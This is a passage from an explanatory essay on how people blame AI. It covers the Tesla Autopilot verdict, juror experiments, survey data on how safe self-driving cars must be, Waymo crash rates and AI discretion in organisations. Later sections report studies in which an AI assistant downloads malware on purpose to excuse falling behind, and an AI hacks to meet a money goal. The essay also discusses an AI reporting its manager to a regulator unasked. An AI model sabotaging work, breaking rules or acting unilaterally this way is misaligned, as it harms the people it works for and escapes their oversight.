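The Chamber's main complaint is that the jury punished Tesla for including some safety technology by demanding more of it. This resembles the idea that people compare machines with a perfect driver, but the plaintiffs' argument does not depend on that standard. A juror could consider it a reasonable precaution to block a system from operating on roads where it does not work, without expecting the car to avoid every crash.

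The verdict partly fits the research on shared driving, since the jury assigned about two-thirds of the responsibility to the human driver. However, Awad and colleagues also predicted that jurors would tend to favor manufacturers in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with the punitive award. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a party that contributed less to a crash can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. One of the questions on appeal is whether Tesla did so under Florida law.

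Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that their attorneys general want the appeals court to cancel the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

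One verdict cannot show whether jurors are harsher toward automation, because we have no trial of the same driver crashing an ordinary car to compare it with. It does show that the outcome can depend heavily on what jurors are asked, since the same jury could blame the driver more than the company and still make the company pay over $240 million.

### Experiments on cars and doctors

In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments about crashes involving a vehicle that was not at fault. Participants assigned more liability when that vehicle was self-driving than when a person was driving it. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to focus on the unusual vehicle and imagine how the crash could have gone differently.

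Blaming a car that made no mistake is a stronger reason for concern than placing extra blame on one that did. A judge could dismiss a claim if the plaintiff had no evidence of a defect, so such blame would not always lead to a payment. It could still affect the outcome of a close case or push a company to settle before trial.

The main legal question for doctors has been whether using AI makes them easier or harder to sue. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer examined this by having 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI and whose patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice.

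Following the AI's advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability when the AI recommended standard care, but doctors who rejected unusual advice and provided standard care gained no similar protection. Participants seem to have treated both ordinary practice and the AI's recommendation as evidence of what a reasonable doctor might do, rather than simply punishing doctors for relying on a machine.

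An AI's findings can also be used as evidence against a doctor. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed than if no AI had been used. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little or no protection.

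The path model can explain this asymmetry. A correct warning shows that the radiologist could have caught the problem, which increases blame. An AI's failure shows only that one system missed it, and jurors may still think that a trained specialist should have caught it. If real juries react the same way, radiologists have a reason to follow up on alarms they believe are false, and patients may undergo unnecessary tests.

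Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy did not find a similar effect when judges consulted an algorithm, so the results on doctors may not apply to every profession. The medical experiments also focus on the doctor's liability and provide little guidance on how a jury would divide fault among a doctor, a hospital and the company that made the AI.

### Whether the law should follow public blame

One argument for following public blame is that juries exist partly to bring the community's judgment into court. If verdicts regularly conflict with what people consider fair, people may lose confidence in the courts. The public also does not seem to want companies to escape liability. Nguyen and colleagues summarize a separate study by Lima and colleagues in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines and expected developers to pay more.

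The argument against basing liability on public blame is that blame varies for reasons that have little to do with preventing or repairing harm. If compensation followed blame closely, the maker of a self-driving car might pay more than a human driver for the same injury, while a lender might face less pressure over a biased algorithm than over a biased loan officer, even though the rejected applicant is harmed equally in both cases.

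Treating people and machines identically may not be right either. A driver who causes a crash can improve only one person's driving, whereas a manufacturer can correct the same fault in every car it has sold. That is a good reason to put more financial pressure on the manufacturer, even if people blame its cars for poor reasons. But the business groups supporting Tesla argue that large and unpredictable verdicts will discourage companies from offering safety features at all. Financial pressure could plausibly lead companies to fix faults or to withhold safety features, and neither the blame experiments nor one Florida verdict can establish which effect is larger.

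In his 2018 article *The Reasonable Computer*, law professor Ryan Abbott proposed a way to correct for harsher treatment of machines. He worries that strict product liability makes a company pay when a human who did the same thing would owe nothing, which discourages automation even when it would save lives. If a company can show that its computers are generally safer than the people they replace, Abbott would have courts judge the computer's action by the standard of negligence. The company would pay only if a reasonable person would have acted differently in the same situation.

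If a child runs out from behind a parked van and a careful human driver could not have stopped in time, the company would not be liable, even if jurors believe that better software could have avoided the crash. The rule would have jurors compare the car with an ordinary driver instead of the perfect one they imagine. Abbott also expects the comparison to reverse eventually. Once computers are clearly safer and widely available, he would judge human defendants by what a reasonable computer would have done, and a person's best efforts might no longer be enough.

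The most serious objection to Abbott's rule is that the child's family would receive nothing from a company that could easily have insured against the accident. Traynor's argument for strict liability still applies, because the family's need does not depend on whether the software outperforms people on average. David Vladeck argued in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that manufacturers should be strictly liable for driverless-car accidents that nobody can explain.

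A machine may also be hard to compare with a reasonable person. An AI can be safer overall and still make an occasional mistake that no attentive human would make, such as failing to recognize a truck in plain view. Abbott's rule would hold the company liable for that mistake but give it no credit in court for the many crashes its cars had avoided. This could be a flaw if the goal is to encourage safer technology, though it also gives the company a reason to eliminate such errors.

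Negligence has further problems when the AI only advises a person. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst argues that users often cannot predict or detect an AI's errors, so a court may find that they acted reasonably even though someone was hurt. Abbott's proposal is mainly about computers that take over a person's task, so it would not resolve these cases. It probably would not have changed the Tesla trial much either, since McGee was still supposed to be driving. Florida's second test for defects already involves reasonable alternatives, so it is closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests.

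Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule to protect victims instead of companies: joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. A victim could then collect full compensation from a company even if jurors had shifted some of the AI's blame to a user with no money. They cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally make each negligent defendant pay only its own share but preserve joint liability for certain kinds of pollution. The researchers acknowledge that a small company with a minor share of the fault could owe nearly all the compensation.

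Their rule would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the answers that had blamed the AI. Participants learned only that the AI could not be at fault, not where its share of the blame should go, so telling jurors directly to add that share to the deployer's might work better. An experiment could give half of the jurors that instruction and check whether they follow it or assign less fault to the AI from the start.

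## Demands that AI be safer or more accurate than people

Regulators and customers have to decide in advance how safe a machine must be, whereas courts judge it after it has hurt someone. In surveys, most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. They also tolerate very few errors from algorithms that predict unpaid debts or crimes, though they are about as strict with human experts.

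### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group read about human-driven cars and the other about self-driving cars. Participants saw traffic risks of different sizes, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they could accept each one. Acceptance fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the risk rose. From this, the researchers could estimate the risk that a given share of people would accept from each type of car and divide one estimate by the other, without asking participants directly for a safety level.

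Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half of the Koreans would accept about 10 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars. In China, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5. On average across a range of acceptance rates, Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe, measured by deaths, and Chinese participants wanted them to be 4.7 times as safe. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4. The researchers conclude that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

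The absolute figures are harder to take literally. South Korea's actual traffic death rate was about 85 per million, roughly eight times what half of the participants said they would accept from human drivers, so people evidently tolerate more risk in practice than they report in a questionnaire.

In a follow-up, 120 young Koreans read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk about as acceptable as an earlier group had found the risk of an ordinary taxi, but they reported more fear and dread. The researchers did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so a smaller safety advantage may be enough for people to find the risk as acceptable.

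In the first survey in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 Americans chose the minimum safety level at which they would accept a ride, either from a self-driving car or from a human working for a company such as Uber. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, meaning that it avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. Respondents were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, participants on average required a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

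More recent British surveys found similar results. In December 2024, the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people about driverless cars with different levels of safety. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 36.8% would use a car as safe as a competent and careful human driver, 56.5% would use one that was slightly safer, and about three-quarters would use one that was much safer. These figures do not show that people have become less demanding since the American surveys, which made different comparisons in a different country. In March 2026, an Opinium poll of 2,050 British adults found that trust in driverless vehicles was still limited.

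### Drivers who overrate themselves

Some of this demand could come from people's opinions of their own driving. A very safe driver would gain little safety from a car that is only 10% safer than average, and many people believe they are very safe drivers. In Shariff and colleagues' first survey, the median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them.

That answer does not prove that people overrate themselves, because most drivers can be safer than average. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten are safer than average. The second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. Most placed themselves in the top quarter, though only half of drivers can be safer than the median.

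In both surveys, people who rated themselves as safer drivers also demanded more of self-driving cars. To test whether the high self-ratings caused the higher demands, Shariff and colleagues told half the participants in an experiment that most people overestimate their abilities, including their driving. These participants rated themselves lower (safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% in the other group) and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not differ detectably from the other group's.

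Overrating therefore seems to explain less of the demand on self-driving cars than the surveys suggested. Some respondents may have chosen high numbers for both questions. Trust is another possible explanation. When Liu, Wang and Vincent described a human driver and a self-driving car with the same safety record, participants trusted the car less, and this difference in trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of its risks.

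### Errors in credit scoring and reoffending predictions

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, analyzed interviews with 3,086 people in Germany about how many errors they expected algorithms to make and how many they would accept. For example, interviewers asked participants to imagine 100 people who could not pay their debts, then asked how many of them a credit agency would wrongly rate as solvent and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. Other questions covered the opposite error, as well as predictions about job applicants, healthy living and whether offenders would commit another crime.

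Participants expected the algorithms to be wrong in about 20% to 30% of cases but would accept only 5% to 7%. Existing systems fall far short of that. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A system that made each type of error 6% of the time would score 0.94 by the researchers' simplified method. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, scores 0.68, and the German credit agency Schufa reports 0.81.

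Even that system could treat many people unfairly. About 21 in every 1,000 Germans default on a credit agreement within a year. At the average error rates that participants accepted, the algorithm would flag 20 of them, but also 58 of the 979 people who would have paid. About three-quarters of the people it flagged would be reliable borrowers. Participants may not have realized this, since the questions did not include the default rate.

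This study found little evidence that people demand more of AI than of humans. For every decision except credit scoring, half of the participants were asked about human experts instead, and they were about as strict as those asked about algorithms. The small differences varied with the type of decision and with age. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans than from algorithms, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms. The evidence that people hold AI to a higher standard is much stronger for driving than for these predictions.

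### The cost of waiting

If a regulator keeps self-driving cars off the road until they are nearly perfect, people will die in crashes that less perfect cars would have avoided. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, modeled early and late introduction of the cars in 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most.

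In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in the US in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, they go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster because they are safer, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

A simplified calculation shows why the delay matters so much. Let D be the number of road deaths in a decade without self-driving cars, m the share of miles that self-driving cars drive, and s the reduction in their death rate compared with human drivers. Then:

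Deaths = D × (1 − m × s)

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so D is 370,000, which is ten years of deaths at that rate. The other figures in the table are invented. The early cars start out slightly safer than human drivers and improve, while the late cars arrive ten years after the early ones and are 90% safer than human drivers from the start.

| Decade | Early cars (m, s) | Deaths | Late cars (m, s) | Deaths |
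|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10%, 30% | 358,900 | None | 370,000 |
| Second | 30%, 70% | 292,300 | 10%, 90% | 336,700 |
| Third | 60%, 90% | 170,200 | 40%, 90% | 236,800 |
| Total | | 821,400 | | 943,500 |

Waiting leads to 122,100 more deaths, but only 11,100 of them occur in the first decade, when the cars are few and only somewhat safer. Most of the benefit of not waiting comes later, because more people are already using the cars by the time they become very safe.

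The calculation assumes that people drive the same amount throughout and that human drivers do not become safer. RAND's model lets users change both assumptions, as well as how quickly the cars spread and improve. The advantage of releasing cars early also depends on whether being on the road is what makes them improve. If companies could make the same progress with simulations and small test fleets, they could release cars that were already much safer, and releasing them early would have less of an advantage.

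Public reaction could reverse the result. Suppose a terrible crash in the first decade frightens people so much that self-driving cars introduced early never account for more than 10% of miles driven, even though they keep improving. Total deaths under early introduction would then be 1,039,700, about 96,000 more than under late introduction. Kalra recognized this danger and thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. Her husband ran a self-driving vehicle company at the time, but RAND states that he had no influence on the research.

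### The record of driverless taxis

Kalra and Groves had to guess how safe the cars would be. Data are now available from driverless taxis, which have been safer than the early introduction scenario assumed for the first years. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crash rates with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

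| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were not the taxi's fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common, and those that injured cyclists 86% less common. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes that caused injuries, which were 48% less common.

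The taxis are about 5.6 times as safe as the average driver on injuries (3.77 divided by 0.67), which is more than the Chinese and Korean participants asked for. But the average driver is fairly easy to beat, since the human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its taxis drive but not for the time of day. The human figures also exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The results may not apply to other places or to other companies' cars.

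The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker because deaths are rare. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths amount to roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only about three deaths in the distance Waymo's taxis have covered. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 260 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than this average.

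Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that proving a self-driving car reliable through test drives alone would take at least hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Small improvements require the most driving to detect. A rule that admits any car 10% safer than the average human driver is difficult to apply, because nobody can tell which cars satisfy it before they are allowed on the road.

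### A careful and competent driver

Great Britain has based its safety standard for self-driving vehicles on a good human driver instead of a numerical target. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The government will use the principles to decide which vehicles to authorize.

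The British government published draft principles in June 2026. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that a vehicle should match a careful and competent driver but need not be better. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that setting one would delay the benefits of the technology. It also wants to stay in line with a draft United Nations regulation that uses almost the same wording. According to BIBA (2026), the trade association for British insurance brokers, Parliament should receive the final principles in 2027.

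The draft describes good driving mainly through behavior: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. Examiners can test these skills before a car has driven the millions of miles that crash statistics require. But a car could pass and still have a rare fault that the examiners did not think to look for, so the law also provides for monitoring after release.

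Whether this standard satisfies people depends on what they think it means. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants broadly accepted the standard once they understood it was higher than the average driver's. But many of those who drove thought most people were already careful and competent drivers, so to them a car that met the standard would be no better than most drivers on the road.

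Participants also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided whatever accident they were discussing. This assumption resembles the comparison with a perfect driver that may increase blame for self-driving cars. People can therefore take "careful and competent" to mean a low standard when they think about other drivers and an almost impossible one when they think about a crash.

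In DG Cities' survey, most people would not use a self-driving car that only met the legal standard. That standard may still be strict enough, because deciding whether to ride in a car is different from deciding whether to allow others to. A cautious driver can reasonably refuse a car that is slightly less safe than she is and still want it to replace a drunk driver.

### Whether a stricter standard is a bias

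People can have reasons other than dislike to demand more of machines, such as the risk that one software fault will affect a whole fleet. A tired driver endangers the people near one car, but every car with the same software may misread the same road sign on the same day. A good safety record is also less reassuring after a major update, because the new version may behave differently. These risks are good reasons to test updates thoroughly and let regulators stop a fleet quickly, but they do not imply that self-driving cars must be five times as safe as human drivers.

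Companies can also prepare in ways that drivers cannot. A driver has perhaps a second to react when a child runs into the road, while engineers can spend months planning for that situation. It is reasonable to expect more of someone who has more opportunity to prevent harm. But this argument supports requiring companies to fix the faults they could reasonably find, even if their cars are already ten times as safe as human drivers on average.

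The argument from consent is that pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to take part in a company's experiment. Even if self-driving cars reduce total deaths, they may kill some people who would otherwise have lived. However, pedestrians don't consent to drunk or careless human drivers either, or to the danger they face when safer cars are kept off the road. The argument is most persuasive when a new car might be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces, and much weaker against taxis that injure pedestrians 93% less often.

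A better reason for caution is that performance is hard to verify. If a company's cars appear to be 10% safer but the margin of error is 30 percentage points, they could well be more dangerous than human drivers. A regulator could sensibly require a larger apparent improvement to be confident that there is any improvement at all. Participants in the British workshops distrusted information directly from manufacturers and wanted independent certification and real-world results. Waymo publishes its underlying data, which lets other researchers check its calculations. The extra margin a regulator requires should shrink as evidence accumulates.

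The case against a stricter standard for AI is that it can cause more deaths than it prevents. A pedestrian is no better off facing the same risk of injury from a person than from a machine. Unless the risks differ in some other way, people who reject only the machine are treating equal risks unequally.

Research on other products suggests that people sometimes do this even when it puts them at greater risk. In experiments that Shariff and colleagues describe, Koehler and Gershoff offered people a choice between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, while the other had a 1% chance of not working but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants were willing to choose the less effective vaccine, apparently because harm from something that should protect them felt like a betrayal. If the harm is no worse than the disease, this choice makes them almost twice as likely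 to suffer.

The demand for much safer self-driving cars is partly reasonable and partly a bias. Regulators have good reason to require strong evidence, careful testing and some margin for error, because a car's safety is uncertain and one fault could affect a whole fleet. But once they have good evidence that a car is safer than the drivers it would replace, they aren't justified in holding it to a fixed requirement such as five times as safe. Shariff and colleagues' participants wanted more from the car even when they were supposed to take its safety level as given, so doubts about verification can explain their answers only if they didn't fully believe the figures.

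### Standards before release and blame after a crash

Someone can demand that a self-driving car be very safe before release without blaming it more than a human driver after a crash. This is because a safety standard concerns how often a whole fleet causes harm, and blame depends on what happened in one case. Waymo's taxis have been in about 180 crashes with injuries, even though their rate of such crashes is much lower than that of human drivers. Some of these crashes were probably unavoidable or someone else's fault, and a strict licensing rule is no reason to blame the taxi for those.

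The arguments for stricter safety standards also apply differently to blame. A whole fleet could share a fault, which is a reason to test a car more thoroughly before release, but this does not make the car more blameworthy for a crash that the fault did not cause. There is good reason to blame a maker that knew about a fault and ignored it, even if its cars are safer overall than human drivers.

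People can find an algorithm's mistake less acceptable than a human's and still blame the algorithm less, as Renier and colleagues' participants did. None of the surveys on required safety levels measured blame, so it is unknown whether the people who demand the safest cars also blame those cars most.

But reactions to a crash can affect which cars people will accept later. The share of Americans who said they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to American Automobile Association polls that Shariff and colleagues cite. The fatal Uber crash in Arizona happened between the two polls, in March 2018. The polls cannot prove that the crash caused the increase, but this kind of reaction could mean that introducing self-driving cars early leads to more deaths.

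Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies could make this reaction worse by promising too much, because a crash feels like a betrayal when the car was supposed to prevent crashes. But DG Cities found in February 2025 that promising a 10% reduction in deaths and serious injuries almost doubled support for introducing self-driving cars. The same promise might win support before a crash and increase anger afterward, but neither study followed people from before a crash to after it.

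## Decisions about letting AI use discretion

An AI has discretion when it has the authority to choose among courses of action where rules and instructions do not settle the matter. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to process applications and tells it to reject every late one. If a woman applies two days late because she was in the hospital, the AI rejects her application, and anyone who finds that unfair can blame the officials who wrote the rule. The office could instead let the AI decide whether her reason justifies an exception. It could go further and let the AI refuse a manager's request to delay applications from one neighborhood, or report the manager to a regulator on its own initiative.

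Governments have long faced the same choice with human officials. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) explain in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that discretion lets officials adapt decisions to individual circumstances but makes the officials harder to hold accountable, because standardized decisions are easier to audit. Removing discretion makes decisions more predictable but not necessarily better. For example, a mandatory arrest policy requires police officers to make an arrest even when it causes harm.

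An organization that gives discretion to an AI also has to consider how the public will react. People may object to the arrangement before anything goes wrong. If something does go wrong, they may blame the organization more or less than if an employee had made the same decision.

### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray report nine studies of whether people want machines to make decisions that affect human lives. In most of them, participants in the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine decision-maker. They rated whether it was appropriate for it to make the decision, whether it should be the one to do so, and whether it should be forbidden from doing so. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means fully permissible.

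| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The gap remained when the machine made the same choice as the doctor and the child recovered, so participants were not objecting only because they expected worse results from machines. Much of the gap was statistically linked to participants seeing the machine as less able to think and feel. The parole comparison is harder to interpret than the others because it compared a supercomputer with a committee that included legal experts and members of the community. Some participants may have wanted several people to decide, whatever they thought of machines.

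These ratings measure whether people think a machine should be allowed to make a decision, not how much they blame it. Someone who thinks a machine should never have made a decision about surgery may blame the hospital for letting it decide.

Bigman and Gray also looked for ways to reduce the aversion. Limiting the machine to giving advice helped. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 wanted a doctor advised by the machine, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the machine. Giving the machine an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable. But participants still rated its capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5, so the result is weak evidence about how people would respond to a machine they believe can feel.

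Better performance made the machine more acceptable only when participants could compare it directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine, compared with 72% when the machine's rate was 95%. In another version, each participant rated only the doctor or only the machine. Participants didn't find either one detectably more acceptable with a 95% success rate than with a 75% rate, even though all of them had read that doctors average 75%. People usually hear about a machine in the news without a human to compare it with, so a good record may reassure them less than the first result suggests.

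### Which uses people accept

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey that covered many more decisions. A representative sample of 589 Americans evaluated 100 uses of AI, with each person rating 12. Participants indicated whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

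| Use | Acceptability | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 68% |
| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
| Issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 52% |
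| Managing salary payments | 4.22 | 50% | 60% |

The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability. Some of that may come from participants trying to answer consistently, because the same people rated both the qualities and the acceptability. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the figure fell to 46.6%, which is still substantial.

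For uses by organizations, the fitted equation is:

Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99A

Each letter is the share of participants, from 0 to 1, who thought the use of AI was risky (R), beneficial (B), dishonest (D) or unnatural (U), or that it reduced accountability (A). The equation predicts 1.83 for criminal sentences and 3.82 for traffic tickets, close to the actual ratings. Of the 1.99-point gap between the two predictions, unnaturalness accounts for 0.66 points, risk for 0.59 and reduced accountability for only 0.10.

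Worry about accountability lowered support for organizational uses of AI but had no detectable effect on support for personal ones. This worry hardly distinguishes prison sentences from traffic tickets, however, because most participants thought using AI for either reduced accountability. The survey also doesn't isolate the effect of discretion, since a prison sentence is far more serious than a ticket. A better test would keep the penalty the same and vary whether the AI followed a fixed schedule or used its own judgment.

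People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). Acceptance may therefore grow as AI spreads, although people who already approve of AI are also more likely to use it.

### When one AI's wrongdoing affects the rest

An organization that lets an AI use discretion may also harm the reputation of other AI systems. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested this with a story about an assistant, either human or AI, who deliberately downloads malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and does the job. Participants rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

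In the first experiment, with about 720 participants, the misconduct made people expect worse behavior from both chatbot and human assistants in general. The two effects did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about AIs or humans as a whole. On a seven-point scale, expected wrongdoing by AIs was 2.51 after the neutral story and 3.61 after the misconduct. For humans, it was 4.05 and 4.15, not a significant difference.

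Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, in which people judge AIs more harshly. Participants' view of AIs did worsen more than their view of humans after they read about Ezal's misconduct, but they still expected less wrongdoing from AIs than from humans. Their view of AIs may have changed more because they started with a better opinion of AIs and knew fewer examples. The researchers' explanation is that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

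Generalizing from one AI to another is sometimes reasonable. Two copies of the same model probably share a fault, but a fault in a benefits office's software is weak evidence of one in a hospital's. Manoli and colleagues cite a finding by Longoni and colleagues that, in the context of government welfare programs, people generalized from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people.

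Outside experiments, a scandal caused by one developer giving its AI too much discretion may also harm its competitors. If so, the developer would bear only part of the damage, and the industry would have a reason to want common limits on discretion. However, participants answered right after reading the story, so the experiments did not measure how long the effect lasts.

### How blame changes the decision to deploy an AI

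Imagine that the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year. Its staff get 400 of them wrong, and an AI would get 200 wrong. Each error does the same harm, but an error by the AI brings the office three times as much blame. If one unit of blame is what the office receives for an error by its staff, the totals are:

| Decision-maker | Errors | Blame per error | Total blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 | 1 | 400 |
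| AI | 200 | 3 | 600 |

Using the AI would minimize harm by preventing 200 errors, but an office that wants to minimize blame will keep its staff instead. Keeping the staff has victims, as keeping safer cars off the road does, but they are hard to identify because nobody knows which applicants the AI would have treated correctly.

An AI reduces harm if it makes fewer errors than the staff. But if each AI error draws m times as much blame as a staff error, the AI reduces blame only if it makes fewer than 1/m as many errors. When m is 3, an office that wants to minimize blame will use the AI only if it makes fewer than a third as many errors as the staff.

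Most organizations presumably care about both errors and blame. If the office considers one unit of blame as bad as w errors, using the staff is as bad as 400 + 400w errors and using the AI is as bad as 200 + 600w. The AI is the better choice whenever w is less than 1, so the office can give blame some weight and still choose the AI.

The multiplier of three is invented, and the experiments do not establish a realistic one. If it were about two, as it was for the taxi company in Stojilović and colleagues' study, an AI that made half as many errors as the drivers would bring the company about as much blame. But a blame rating twice as high does not necessarily mean twice as many lawsuits or lost customers. The reaction could also be much stronger if journalists covered the AI's errors more than the drivers'.

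### Using AI as a shield

The incentive reverses where people react less strongly to an AI. Suppose a lender's errors consist of wrongly rejecting people because of race. The AI makes 800 of these errors and the staff make 400, but each AI error brings the lender a third as much blame. Total blame falls from 400 to about 267. A lender that wanted to minimize blame would use the AI even though it discriminated against twice as many people. By the same calculation as before, a lender that also cared about the errors would choose the AI only if it considered one unit of blame worse than three errors.

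Research on discrimination makes this temptation plausible, but the evidence is clearer for outrage than for blame, and people often blame companies heavily for what their AI does. Colorado's new law would stop the lender from using the automated system as an excuse in court, but it cannot increase public outrage.

Managers can also avoid blame by giving an AI a goal and leaving the method to its discretion. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, a user who asked an AI only for money received much less blame for its hacking than one who ordered it to hack. A manager who suspects that an AI will break the rules to meet a target therefore has a reason not to ask how it plans to meet it. Eriksson and colleagues cite work by Köbis and colleagues showing that delegating to AI can increase dishonest behavior. Managers might lose this protection if people learned that they expected the misconduct,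 because the user in the experiment seemed to have made an innocent request.

### What developers let their models decide

Organizations can only give an AI the discretion that its developer allows. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the company's intended limits by ranking instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the instructions of companies that build products on its models, and the requests of users. Guidelines come last, and a model can set them aside when the context suggests it. For example, a model should avoid swearing unless a user wants it to talk like a pirate.

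The model has the most discretion in matters of style and much less where serious harm is possible. Its fixed rules are mostly prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model should do nothing by default. Doing nothing is predictable, but it can also cause harm, as when a patient needs urgent help.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for using explicit rules. The public can examine and criticize the rules, which also make behavior more predictable when a model knows little about a user's situation or about safeguards outside the conversation. OpenAI adds that intelligence alone cannot settle disputes about values, so a more capable model still needs guidance. But OpenAI does not think rules can cover everything, and it expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills such as communicating uncertainty and respecting the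 limits of a task.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic keeps rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions and wants Claude to apply general principles elsewhere. Anthropic argues that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could backfire, because Claude might learn to put procedure ahead of helping people.

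### Reporting wrongdoing unasked

Reporting wrongdoing is a harder case than refusing a request. An AI that refuses to delay applications from one neighborhood limits only its own part in the plan. If it also contacts a regulator, it exposes private information and accuses someone, which nobody can fully undo.

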